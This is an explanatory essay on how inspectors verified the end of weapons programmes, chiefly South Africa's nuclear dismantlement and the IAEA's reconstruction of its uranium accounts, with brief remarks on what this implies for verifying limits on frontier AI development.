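# Verified dismantlement of weapons programmes in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, and what it implies for AI

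## What a weapons programme consists of and how its end is verified

Verified dismantlement means taking apart a state's weapons programme and having outside inspectors check the result, either during the work or afterwards. Several states have abandoned nuclear weapons research or handed back inherited weapons, but Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, counts only three major cases in which inspectors systematically verified the end of a nuclear weapons programme: South Africa, Iraq and Libya, all between 1991 and 2004. Kelley is an American weapons engineer who served as an inspector in all three.

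The three cases have little in common. South Africa built a handful of bombs, took them apart in secret and invited inspectors in afterwards. Iraq lost a war in 1991, and the United Nations ordered the destruction of its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. Libya gave up an unfinished nuclear programme in late 2003 and let other countries ship the equipment out. Frontier AI development means the most capable AI models at a given time and the work that produces them. An agreement to dismantle it would raise the same problems that inspectors met in these countries, which were identifying what had to be taken apart, confirming that nothing remained, and estimating how soon a government that changed its mind could start again.

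### The parts of a programme

A weapons programme consists of the materials, production plants, tools, documents, suppliers and trained people a state uses to make a weapon. In a nuclear programme the material matters most. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that splits readily enough for a bomb. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and bombs normally use a much higher share. Some bombs instead use plutonium, which reactors produce.

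Gas centrifuges are one way to turn natural uranium into HEU. A centrifuge spins gaseous uranium at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre a little richer in uranium-235. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, a plant passes it through a great many of them in turn. The same machines also make low-enriched fuel for power stations, so the presence of a centrifuge does not show what its owner intends to use it for.

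Inspectors can count, weigh, analyse and seal material, and a state that has lost its stock must make more at a plant. Plants are large and fixed in place, and they can be blown up or converted to civil work. Tools are harder to deal with because many are dual-use, meaning they have civil as well as weapons uses, and a country cannot give up every precision lathe and press without giving up a good part of its industry. Individual machines do carry serial numbers, and Kelley recalls that the centrifuge specialists who went into Iraq were searching for the exact numbers of manufacturing machines that foreign firms had delivered.

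Destroying documents proves much less, because copies may survive, and copies can spread by accident as well as deliberately. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Army office published captured Iraqi papers online, including parts of a declaration that contained sensitive information on bomb design. The IAEA's Iraq office asked for their removal, but Kelley notes that nobody knows how many people had read or copied them by then.

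Suppliers are outside the country, so inspectors working inside it cannot reach them. Libya bought its enrichment technology from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which also supplied drawings for a bomb. The main tool against suppliers is export control. The exporting states in the Nuclear Suppliers Group keep one list of specifically nuclear goods and another of dual-use goods, and they agree on conditions for selling either.

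Inspectors can identify and interview the people who worked on a programme, but no agreement can remove what they know. In *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025) observe that a government can close its weapons institutes fairly easily, but that eliminating the knowledge behind them is close to impossible. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it through practice and documents do not fully record it. Someone who steals a drawing therefore does not acquire the tacit knowledge needed to use it. This knowledge also fades as engineers retire, so rebuilding is easier in the first years after dismantlement than a generation later.

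Mayhew and colleagues also count delivery vehicles, the missiles and aircraft that carry a weapon, as part of a nuclear capability. States are reluctant to give them up because almost all of them can also carry conventional weapons.

### What the treaty requires and what inspectors may see

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify this. In exchange, the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. It does not ban highly enriched uranium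 (HEU) as such. Kelley points out that a state that complies with its safeguards agreement may in theory hold even weapon-grade uranium, provided the IAEA can account for it.

Safeguards are the IAEA's accounting and inspection of a state's nuclear material, and how much they reveal depends on the agreement the state has signed. The oldest type of agreement covers only the items it lists. South Africa had this type before 1991. Inspectors regularly visited a research reactor, a laboratory for handling radioactive material and a power station, and never found any weapons work there. The weapons programme was at other sites, which South Africa had no duty to declare.

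A comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the treaty requires of members without nuclear weapons, goes much further. It covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities in the state, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). The government reports all the material it holds, describes its facilities and updates the account as material moves, and inspectors compare these records with what they can measure. But ore still in the mine or the mill falls outside the regular procedures, and routine inspections concentrate on declared places. The IAEA may in principle demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, but Kelley judges that it has lost that right by not using it. The only exceptions he names, both minor, are Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993.

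Iraq signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement in the 1970s but still built a secret enrichment programme. The discovery of programmes like this one led the IAEA to draw up the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can choose to add to their agreements. A state that does so must also report on uranium mines and ore plants, exempted material and certain wastes, and must give inspectors wider access to suspicious sites. The protocol did not exist when inspections began in South Africa and Iraq.

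Even with both documents in force, the system focuses on nuclear material. A factory making the high explosives for a bomb would not normally appear in any declaration, and the IAEA employs very few people who know how a nuclear weapon works, because spreading that knowledge would defeat the agency's purpose. Verifying the end of a whole programme therefore requires powers and specialists that ordinary safeguards do not provide.

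### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a state declares 400 kilograms of HEU in one storage building, and inspectors weigh and sample the contents and find 400 kilograms. The declaration is correct, meaning that what the state said is true. If an army warehouse elsewhere in the country holds another 30 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, the declaration is still correct but incomplete, because the state left out something it had to declare. The warehouse holds slightly more than 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in the form of HEU, the amount at which the IAEA can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb.

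Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by working through the items it lists, but checking that it is complete requires evidence that nothing else exists anywhere in the country. One hidden drum would disprove completeness, while a hundred empty buildings only make it more plausible. Inspectors therefore have to build the case indirectly. They can check whether the amounts a plant produced fit its records of electricity, feed and waste (the idea behind a material balance, which compares what went in with what came out and what remains). They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, study satellite images, follow purchase orders and question staff. They have to investigate rumours too. In Iraq, a team took on French military divers to search the Tigris for the cooling-water intakes of a reactor rumoured to be hidden beneath a housing complex. They found nothing, which counted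 in Iraq's favour on that rumour but did not help settle others.

This explains why Kelley describes checking that declarations are correct and complete as the longest phase of any denuclearisation, after the weapons are gone and the material has left the country or is being monitored. It also explains the careful wording of the IAEA's most favourable finding, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA can draw this conclusion only where a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol are both in force, and where it has found *no indication* of diverted material, misused facilities or undeclared activities. The IAEA says that absolute assurance is impossible and that it aims for credible assurance. By the end of 2022 it had drawn the conclusion for 74 countries, according to the Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to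 the NPT NNWS* (2024).

### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

A correct and complete account tells other states what a government has today, but they will also want to know how easily it could rebuild its programme. Diplomats call the desired quality irreversibility, though the dictionary sense of the word does not fit. Wilton Park's *WP2019 Pre reading document* (2023), a background paper for a conference on the subject, says it is hard to imagine a state for which rebuilding would be impossible, because the expertise will last for generations and peaceful nuclear industry keeps much of the infrastructure alive. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) instead treats irreversibility as a scale, from steps that are easily undone to those that are very expensive to reverse, and suggests calling such a state "unarmed" rather than "disarmed". Later work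 added the time that rebuilding would take and the chance that others would notice. Irreversibility here means how long, costly and visible reconstitution (the rebuilding of a dismantled programme) would be, though experts still dispute whether the term implies more than anyone can deliver.

Where a state falls on the scale depends heavily on what it keeps. For a country that has dismantled all its warheads, Cliff and colleagues look first at finished bomb cores, then at weapons-usable material in other forms, then at the capacity to produce more material and shape it, and finally at assembly plants and delivery systems. In the IAEA's planning figures, a prepared state would need about 7 to 10 days to turn HEU metal into finished bomb components, one to three weeks if it started from HEU oxide, and 3 to 12 months if it started from low-enriched or natural uranium. The last route takes longest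 because the uranium must first be enriched, a stage that a state can skip if it keeps its HEU. These estimates assume that every necessary plant already exists and that the rest of the bomb is ready, so a state that had to enrich uranium but had no enrichment plant would need far longer.

Good inspection does not by itself move a state along this scale. Cliff and colleagues object to treating verification and irreversibility as inseparable, because monitoring can deter a government by making discovery likely but cannot stop one that has decided to rearm anyway. For example, a tonne of HEU under IAEA seal is thoroughly verified but very easy to put back to use.

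### Rebuilding, detecting, responding

The two ideas meet in time. Mayhew and colleagues describe safeguards as a means of detecting diversion early enough for the international community to respond. The same reasoning applies to a whole programme and gives a simple test. Dismantlement protects other states if

**time to rebuild > time to detect rebuilding + time to respond**

with the rebuilding and detection clocks both starting on the day the state begins. The slowest missing part largely determines the time to rebuild, since a state can work on several parts at once. Detection depends on how visible the work is and how much inspectors may see. The response covers everything between the first solid evidence and the moment the rebuilding stops, including the months in which governments argue over what the evidence means.

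Suppose a hypothetical state has shipped out its HEU and demolished its centrifuge plant but kept its engineers. It would need 36 months to build a new plant, enrich uranium and produce one bomb. Inspectors would notice after 14 months, and other governments would need another 12 to agree on pressure strong enough to end the project. Detection and response would together take 26 months, which leaves a margin of 10 months.

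If the same state keeps enough HEU for one bomb in a sealed store, it needs only 6 months to rebuild. Inspectors would find the broken seal within a month, far sooner than they would have found a secret plant, but the response takes another 12 months. Detection and response would therefore take up to 13 months, more than twice the time available. Even instant detection would be too late, because the response alone takes longer than rebuilding, so better inspection can't solve the problem in the way that removing the material can, by making rebuilding take longer.

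All three numbers are guesses in any real case, so a cautious government would compare its shortest estimate for rebuilding with its longest estimates for the other two. Completeness also matters, because if the first state had hidden those 30 kilograms in the warehouse, outsiders would believe they had 36 months when they had about six. The last term is political. Mayhew and colleagues stress that irreversibility needs governments willing to act on a detected violation, which no inspectorate can provide.

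### Who decided, who dismantled, who verified

Ordinary safeguards do not cover a whole weapons programme, so inspectors worked under a different authority in each of the three countries. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles. A special IAEA unit, the Action Team, handled the nuclear side and answered to both the Council and the IAEA's director general. No such mandate applied to South Africa or Libya, where access depended largely on each country's cooperation. Kelley warns against assuming that success in one setting shows what inspectors could do in another.

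| | South Africa | Iraq | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Its own government, in secret | The UN Security Council, after Iraq's defeat in 1991 | Its own government, in 2003 |
| Who dismantled | South Africa, before inspectors saw the weapons | Largely UNSCOM and the Action Team, by destruction and removal | Largely the United States, by removing equipment and material |
| Who verified | The IAEA | UNSCOM and its successor from 1999; the Action Team for nuclear matters | The IAEA, with weapons specialists from two nuclear-weapon states |
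| Under what authority | A comprehensive safeguards agreement (1991) and a voluntary invitation (1993) | Security Council Resolution 687 and later resolutions | Libya's consent, without a Security Council mandate |

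## How South Africa dismantled its bombs in secret, 1989–1993

Of the three countries, only South Africa had finished bombs to take apart. Its programme had been small and cheap. Stumpf, who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that ran the dismantling, put the total cost at less than 680 million rand (about 200 million US dollars) over ten years (Stumpf 1995).

### The plant, the workshops and the seven devices

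The uranium for the bombs came from the Y-Plant, a pilot enrichment plant next to the Pelindaba nuclear research centre west of Pretoria. The plant swirled a mixture of uranium gas and hydrogen through small fixed tubes instead of using centrifuges. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) calls this process inefficient and energy-intensive. The plant delivered its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that interviewed many of those involved, estimates that the plant produced about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched above 80 per cent before it closed.

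Armscor, the state-owned arms manufacturer, built bombs at a site called Circle, about 15 kilometres from Pelindaba. The windowless building stood deep inside a vehicle-testing ground, and the sign at the turn-off read only "Workshop". In the early 1980s about 100 people worked on the programme, 20 of whom built the devices. By 1989 the staff had grown to 300. That year, builders were just finishing Advena, a complex five minutes away where Armscor planned to develop more advanced weapons.

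Published counts of the arsenal differ mainly because writers classify one device differently. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that South Africa had built six of seven planned devices, while Kelley lists one demonstration device, five complete weapons and one unfinished weapon. De Klerk's six include the demonstration device, which government scientists built in 1978 for an underground test and loaded with HEU in November 1979. It was never suitable for delivery by aircraft. Armscor made the other five during the 1980s, along with the HEU core and some other parts of a seventh. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes all six finished devices as air-deliverable, but only five were. Neither count includes an earlier test assembly from 1977, which never contained HEU.

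The five weapons were also newer than the dates suggest. Stumpf says production ran steadily at slightly less than one weapon a year from 1982. Kelley says a dummy test in about 1982 exposed a serious safety defect, and that Armscor completed no usable weapon until 1988. He dates most of the arsenal to 1988 and 1989. The Institute for Science and International Security dates the first fully approved weapon to August 1987, much closer to Kelley's date than to Stumpf's.

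South African officials insist they never intended to use the bombs in battle. Under a strategy adopted in 1978, the government would neither confirm nor deny having them. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, it would tell Western governments privately, and if that brought no help, it would announce the weapons or test one underground. Many members of the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against white minority rule (apartheid), did not believe the officials and thought the government would have used the bombs on black Africans.

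### Taking the devices apart

P. W. Botha limited the programme to seven devices in September 1985. De Klerk succeeded him in September 1989. Barletta and Ellington (1999), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, record that de Klerk told his senior advisers that month that South Africa would have to dismantle both apartheid and its nuclear weapons programme to end its isolation. Officials from the Atomic Energy Corporation, Armscor and the defence force drew up a plan, which the cabinet approved in November. The Y-Plant officially closed on 1 February 1990. On 26 February de Klerk gave written orders to end the programme, dismantle every weapon, melt down the uranium and return it to the Atomic Energy Corporation.

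Each device consisted of two sections, with part of the HEU in each. Destroying one section of every device first would have disabled the whole arsenal quickly. De Klerk chose to take apart one complete device at a time, which was slower but left him with usable weapons until the last one was dismantled. Wynand Mouton, a retired physics professor whom de Klerk had appointed as independent auditor, thought the slower method would also help the staff get used to the decision to disarm.

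Work began in July 1990. Technicians at Circle removed the HEU, melted it and cast it into ingots, which they stored on shelves designed to prevent an accidental chain reaction. Drivers then took the metal to Pelindaba at night. Armscor posted soldiers along the road at first but withdrew them when local people became curious and one demanded to know what was going on. The last HEU reached Pelindaba on the night of 5 to 6 September 1991.

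South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July, promising not to possess nuclear weapons, but for the next eight weeks it still had bomb uranium at a secret weapons site. The safeguards agreement, which obliged the government to declare its nuclear material, took effect on 16 September, ten days after the last delivery.

Accounts conflict on what else remained at Circle by then. Stumpf says that South Africa had fully dismantled its deterrent before it joined the treaty. Kelley says that only the HEU had gone, and that the weapons otherwise stayed intact in storage until 1993 in case the government wanted to restart the programme. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that the main non-nuclear components and the detailed drawings still existed after the HEU had left, and that staff began destroying many of them in 1992. Kelley inspected the sites in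 1993, though he wrote much of his account from memory after the IAEA had lost its files. Stumpf had an obvious interest in showing that the country joined the treaty without weapons. It seems likely that much of the hardware still existed when South Africa joined the treaty, and that Stumpf counted a bomb without its uranium as dismantled.

Once the uranium had left, workers cleaned out the processing area at Circle, removing walls, breaking up the concrete floor and reducing radioactivity to the natural background level. An Armscor official said they wanted the room clean enough that they could plausibly deny the programme, and several of those involved did not expect the government ever to reveal it. The Atomic Energy Corporation cleared the high-enrichment part of the Y-Plant and used the space for a laser enrichment project, which was under IAEA safeguards and designed only for reactor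 fuel. Circle and Advena became commercial workshops.

Staff destroyed the components and papers last. They cut up the steel gun barrels from the bombs and shredded most of the classified documents, and they were still destroying minor parts in 1994. South African History Online puts the number of destroyed documents at about 12,000. Barletta and Ellington note that officials destroyed the last papers on nuclear policy on 24 March 1993, the day de Klerk told parliament about the programme.

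### Why the government kept quiet, and why it stopped

South Africa was not one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had to disarm before it could join. Stumpf adds that the treaty's obligations start on the day a state joins. A new member must account for the nuclear material and facilities it has, but it need not describe a weapons programme it has already ended. De Klerk's government could therefore join without mentioning the bombs.

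He could also have disclosed them voluntarily, and Stumpf says the government considered doing so when it joined. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Stumpf said the government decided against it because officials feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq and because political strife at home made an admission difficult. But fear of Iraqi-style inspections cannot explain the original decision to keep the dismantling secret, because the government classified the project as top secret when it set it up, more than a year before inspectors began work in Iraq in May 1991.

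Domestic politics fits the earlier period better. The historian Robin Möser's *Disarming Apartheid* (2024) draws on new archival material and interviews. According to a review by MacKinnon (2025), it finds that de Klerk's government delayed signing the treaty partly because it feared a backlash from white conservatives who opposed the end of apartheid. The government also wanted neighbouring African states to sign first, so that it could present the outcome as a diplomatic success.

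Secrecy became harder to keep after IAEA inspectors arrived in November 1991 and found a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal among the declared material. Press leaks followed, and in late 1992 the ANC began to allege that the government might have hidden some of the uranium. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a secret brief written the day after de Klerk's speech, describes the announcement as an attempt to end scrutiny at home and abroad. The Independent reported that de Klerk wanted to put South Africa's treaty commitments "above doubt".

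De Klerk told parliament that South Africa had never carried out a secret test, had received no weapons technology from another country and had destroyed all the hardware and design information. He promised inspectors full access to the former sites and their records. "This country will never be able to build a nuclear device again," he said afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*.

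### Competing accounts of the motive

De Klerk and Stumpf both say that the threat had receded, and Möser also treats this as the main cause. Cuba had about 50,000 soldiers in neighbouring Angola at the peak. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed on a phased withdrawal, and the Berlin Wall fell a year later. South Africa no longer needed a deterrent designed to bring Western help against a Soviet-backed invasion.

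That explains why the bombs had become useless, but the government could have locked them away at little cost. Its wish to end South Africa's isolation better explains why it destroyed them and joined the treaty. De Klerk gave this reason to his advisers in September 1989. According to Stumpf, officials in the 1980s thought joining would bring no real benefit without political reform, and the advantages became clear once reform was under way.

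After comparing three explanations for the decision, Babbage instead finds it most plausible that the white government acted out of fear that a black-majority government would misuse the weapons. South African History Online reports that some American and British officials took this motive seriously at the time, but that most people involved in the decision later denied it. Möser found no evidence for it in the archives or in his interviews.

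His failure to find any is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because the government destroyed many of the relevant papers and the surviving participants have good reason to deny the motive. MacKinnon also criticises the book for paying little attention to the ANC, whose own sources might have helped. Still, Babbage's explanation is hard to reconcile with de Klerk's government leaving its successor hundreds of kilograms of HEU, the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, though under IAEA safeguards. Fear of an ANC bomb may have influenced some officials, but the evidence that it was the main reason is weak.

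Kelley adds that the programme was failing to meet its own aims, because rival organisations pursued conflicting goals and delivered the weapons too late. The armed forces had little use for a handful of bombs and did not object when de Klerk abolished them. These problems help to explain the limit Botha imposed in 1985, while the war in Angola was still going badly. The other explanations don't account for that limit. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that Botha was worried about rising costs.

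### What the order of steps cost

South Africa had good reason to destroy the design papers, because hundreds of employees who might have taken copies were about to lose their jobs during a change of government.

The government destroyed the papers and dismantled the devices before any outsider had seen them. Inspectors can weigh an ingot but cannot tell from it how many bombs the metal came from. The cleaning at Circle removed traces of uranium that inspectors could have sampled. The policy papers might have shown what successive governments had ordered and whether de Klerk's account left anything out. Heinonen (2016), in *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, notes that South Africa's chemical and biological programmes received no international verification.

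Within days of the speech, Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* reported an estimate by Gary Milhollin, an American nuclear weapons expert, that six bombs would have needed 150 kilograms of enriched uranium. That left another 250 kilograms unexplained. His figure works out at 25 kilograms per bomb, but South Africa's crude design used about 55. At that rate, seven cores contain 385 kilograms, which accounts for most of the gap. Inspectors could have confirmed this quickly by examining one intact device, but the bombs had already been dismantled, so they had to rely on records and measurements. They eventually accepted South Africa's account.

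Mouton's audit covered only part of the dismantlement. He tracked the HEU from the weapons back to the Atomic Energy Corporation, and Kelley thinks this part went well. Mouton did not oversee the destruction of the technical documents or the other components, and Kelley calls the destruction of the components haphazard.

Some evidence survived. Circle kept the manufacturing file for each device, with the dates of its production, maintenance and destruction, so that outsiders could see that the bombs had existed. Harris, in *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy*, describes the shredding as part of a much wider destruction of state records between 1990 and 1994, but finds evidence that some nuclear papers escaped it. In July 1993, Armscor filled its two underground test shafts in the Kalahari Desert with concrete while IAEA inspectors watched. The inspectors could also have watched it cut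 up the gun barrels if de Klerk had made his announcement before the work began.

### What South Africa kept

De Klerk's claim that the country could never build another bomb overlooked much of what remained:

- The HEU stayed in the country under IAEA inspection. Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated the stock at about 330 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium and 55 kilograms enriched to 80 per cent, which matches six weapon-grade cores and the core of the demonstration device. Later South African governments refused American requests to give it up.
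- A second, much larger enrichment plant, which made low-enriched fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station, ran until March 1995. It closed because its fuel was too expensive.
- About half of Advena's staff lost their jobs in 1991, and others followed. Some key people moved to Pretoria Metal Pressings, an Armscor company next door to Advena. Kelley suspects that work by underemployed engineers at Circle may have helped the Khan smuggling network.
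- Specialised machines went to Pretoria Metal Pressings and the aircraft manufacturer Denel Aviation. Advena even advertised one of its milling machines with a drawing of equipment from its unfinished bomb research, without saying what the drawing showed. The damaged gun barrels stayed in storage, where Kelley thinks they could have served as models for a new programme.
- The engineers who did the dismantling concentrated on hardware. They paid little attention to computer programs or to files at the Atomic Energy Corporation. Somchem, an explosives factory near Cape Town where the first bomb experiments had taken place, also kept its test facilities and experienced staff. Kelley considers it a better starting point for a new programme than the former weapons sites.

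## How the IAEA checked South Africa's account, 1991–2012

From November 1991, IAEA inspectors checked whether South Africa had declared all its nuclear material, as its new safeguards agreement required. After de Klerk's speech in March 1993, they also had to establish that the bombs had existed and were gone, though no agreement required South Africa to let them investigate this. Kelley estimates that the weapons inquiry took about 30 person-days in the field, while checking the uranium account took hundreds.

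South Africa submitted its list of nuclear material on 30 October 1991. Inspectors could weigh and sample everything on the list, but the IAEA's member states had also asked whether the list was complete. To answer that, the inspectors had to work out how much HEU the Y-Plant had ever made.

### The material balance

An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235. It only moves the isotope from one stream of uranium into another, so everything that went in must still be somewhere:

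**uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses**

The feed is usually natural uranium and the product is enriched uranium. The waste is depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, and there is much more of it than of the product. Losses include gas that escapes or reacts with the inside of the plant. Inspectors fill in each term from records and measurements, and they call any remaining difference "material unaccounted for". Such a difference may mean that somebody removed uranium, or it may only reflect poor measurement.

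Suppose a plant received 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 over its lifetime, contained in about 700 tonnes of natural uranium. Its records show 600 kilograms in the product, 4,300 in the waste and 50 in losses, which leaves 50 kilograms unaccounted for. A 1 per cent error in the feed figure would produce the same gap without any theft. Yet 50 kilograms is twice the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as significant for one bomb, and roughly the amount of uranium-235 in one of South Africa's own bombs. Inspectors could not tell from the balance alone whether the gap came from theft or a measurement error.

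The uncertainty in the total depends on whether the errors are random or repeated. If the plant drew up 15 yearly balances and each had a random error of 1 per cent, the errors would partly cancel out and leave an uncertainty of about 13 kilograms. If one faulty instrument read 1 per cent too high every year, the errors would add up to the full 50 kilograms. Inspectors therefore look hardest for repeated errors, and the same arithmetic would apply to a count of AI chips.

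### Fifteen years of logs

South Africa first offered the Y-Plant's operating records, but the inspectors thought these were not enough. It then added the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980, figures for imported uranium and the records of the Z-Plant, the larger plant that made fuel for Koeberg. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors wrote in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) that, fortunately, nobody had destroyed them.

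In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations recorded by PNNL, an American government laboratory, former inspectors describe reconstructing 15 years of operations with hand calculators. They worried that the logs might be forgeries. South Africa would not let the records leave the country but allowed the team to take samples. The FBI and agencies in other countries dated the ink and paper, and all reached the same result. The inspector who did most of the calculations said he had never doubted the logs, because the people who kept them had personal habits that would have been very hard to fake.

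The first calculations showed what the IAEA called "apparent discrepancies" in uranium-235 at both plants. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), an account by three of the inspectors, says the discrepancies were in a direction that could mean uranium-235 was missing from the inventory. The IAEA's public reports do not give the amounts in kilograms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap was closer to a tenth of the uranium-235 needed for one bomb or to enough for several.

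The most likely cause was poor measurement of the waste, which was depleted uranium. Managers at the Y-Plant had measured their HEU carefully because it was valuable. They saw little financial value in the waste and had no formal programme for checking its measurement, although it made up a major part of the uranium-235 balance. They also disliked stopping production to drain equipment, so they never knew exactly how much uranium was inside the plant when they took stock. South Africa had calculated its own figures for unaccounted material every year, but the inspectors considered them too uncertain to use.

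The inspectors went back through the Y-Plant's records, particularly those on HEU that workers had recovered after the plant closed, and this greatly reduced the discrepancy. They also calculated how much HEU the plant could have produced. For this they used thousands of daily records of which separation units were running, how much uranium went in and how enriched it was, along with technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the South African process. The calculated output agreed with the amount South Africa had declared.

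The production estimate is the stronger evidence because it did not rely on the badly measured waste. It was reliable only if the logs were genuine, so the ink tests mattered.

The IAEA examined the Z-Plant later because it made only low-enriched fuel. Von Baeckmann and colleagues report that, for one period, the operating logs showed much more uranium-235 going into the waste store than the accounts did. The accountants had repeatedly entered incorrect standard values, and these errors did not cancel out over time. The operators had recorded the actual transfers more accurately. Samples of the stored waste supported the operators' figures, and correcting the accounts removed most of the discrepancy.

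Some of the missing uranium was in thousands of drums of waste on a hill at Pelindaba, which held depleted uranium, old filters and scrap. Inspectors had to measure a sample of the drums to account for all the uranium. The sample had to be random, so they sometimes had to reach the last drum in the last row, at a site where Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, recalled cobras and pythons everywhere.

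### Checking weapons that no longer existed

South Africa's uranium accounts pointed to a weapons programme before de Klerk admitted to one. The country had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could have needed, and Perricos said the IAEA would have had to raise the matter itself if the government had stayed silent.

Inspectors visited South Africa's nuclear test site in 1992 but could not identify it as one. Other governments had given the IAEA information about the site, Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari. The team saw a corrugated metal building with a large concrete ramp on the floor, which their hosts said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. According to Stumpf, the government had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of its two test shafts in 1987, so the inspectors were probably standing almost on top of the shaft. They took samples and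 reported no evidence of a nuclear test, which South Africa had never carried out. Officials had readily granted access but claimed not to know exactly what had happened at the site, which made the access much less useful.

The government disclosed the weapons programme in a speech in March 1993. Two inspectors were already at Pelindaba that day, working on the uranium discrepancies, and they visited the main weapons sites the next day. Larger visits followed in April, June and August. Kelley was the only IAEA employee with the clearance to examine bomb designs. Most of the records were in Afrikaans, so Perricos brought a Norwegian colleague who had spent a long time in Dutch-speaking Belgium. They spent about four days in a vault comparing papers.

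South Africa had already destroyed most of the evidence, but inspectors could still compare the surviving records and parts. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes manufacturing files from Circle, brief handwritten lists of dismantled parts, and some damaged parts that Armscor had kept. The identification numbers on the parts matched the records. Inspectors also compared Armscor's HEU records with those of the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had supplied the HEU, and concluded that Armscor had returned all of it. Anyone hiding a bomb would have had to falsify both organisations' records in matching ways.

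Two gaps remained in the records. Nobody had listed the non-nuclear parts of the demonstration device during its dismantlement, and no such list existed for the earlier experimental models. Neither organisation had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experiments, because both regarded it as ordinary metal. The IAEA saw no indication that substantial amounts were missing, but it could not draw up a balance. The uranium gap is less serious than a gap in the HEU account would be, since neither material can fuel a bomb of this type without further enrichment.

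The team also visited places where the bombs had been or might have gone, including an abandoned coal mine that had briefly housed the first device and an ammunition depot vault intended for others. Kelley recalls that inspectors unexpectedly found small amounts of HEU at a firing site. They traced the contamination to a workshop that had handled both natural uranium and HEU.

After making their comparisons, the inspectors wanted the remaining sensitive parts, photographs and drawings destroyed. They counted a part as destroyed if nobody could measure its critical dimensions or recognise what it was for, or if restoring it would be no quicker or cheaper than making a new one.

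They applied a similar test to the shafts at Vastrap. Armscor had to make reopening them harder or more expensive than digging new ones. Perricos says the air force had the wrong coordinates and flew around looking for the site. Armscor put sand and reinforced concrete plugs into the shafts that July, and members of the team confirmed on 11 August that this met the test, though South Africa could still have dug new shafts.

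### Suppliers and delivery systems

The IAEA agreed in advance not to investigate two subjects. The first was the foreign supply of materials, equipment, expertise and information. South Africa had bought these under sanctions, and disclosure could have led to the prosecution of people and companies still in the country. The second was the military systems for delivering the bombs, because questions about them could have exposed its conventional forces only a few years after the war in Angola. South Africa dealt with its missiles separately, by letting American personnel destroy much of its capacity to make them.

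Kelley considers both restrictions reasonable and says they did not prevent the IAEA from reaching its conclusions. This is easy to accept for the restriction on delivery systems, which have no bearing on how much uranium South Africa had or how many bombs it built.

The restriction on suppliers is harder to dismiss. In 1992 South Africa had already refused to name the countries or firms that had sold it uranium outside safeguards, and it withheld the shipping documents. Inspectors could therefore check the declared imports only against South Africa's own records. Undeclared imports would have added uranium to the feed side of the balance unnoticed. Low-enriched uranium would have mattered most, because a plant can make more HEU from it than from natural uranium. The inspectors analysed samples from the plants and found no evidence that the plants had used imported low-enriched uranium.

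That considerably reduces the risk of hidden HEU. But it left the suppliers free to sell to other countries, and it does not address Kelley's suspicion that staff at Circle may have helped the Khan network.

### What the IAEA concluded, and when

The IAEA worded its findings cautiously. In September 1992 it reported that the team "found no evidence" that South Africa's declared inventory was incomplete, even though the uranium-235 balances still showed discrepancies. A year later it wrote that "it is reasonable to conclude" that the amount of HEU the Y-Plant could have made was "consistent with the amounts declared in the initial report". On the weapons, the team "found no indication to suggest that there remain any sensitive components" that South Africa had not made useless or converted to other uses.

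von Baeckmann and colleagues came to the same view in 1995, after the Z-Plant discrepancy had been resolved. They saw no reason to think that the inventory was incomplete or that any of the weapons programme survived. They added that some uncertainty always remains when a large nuclear programme first comes under safeguards.

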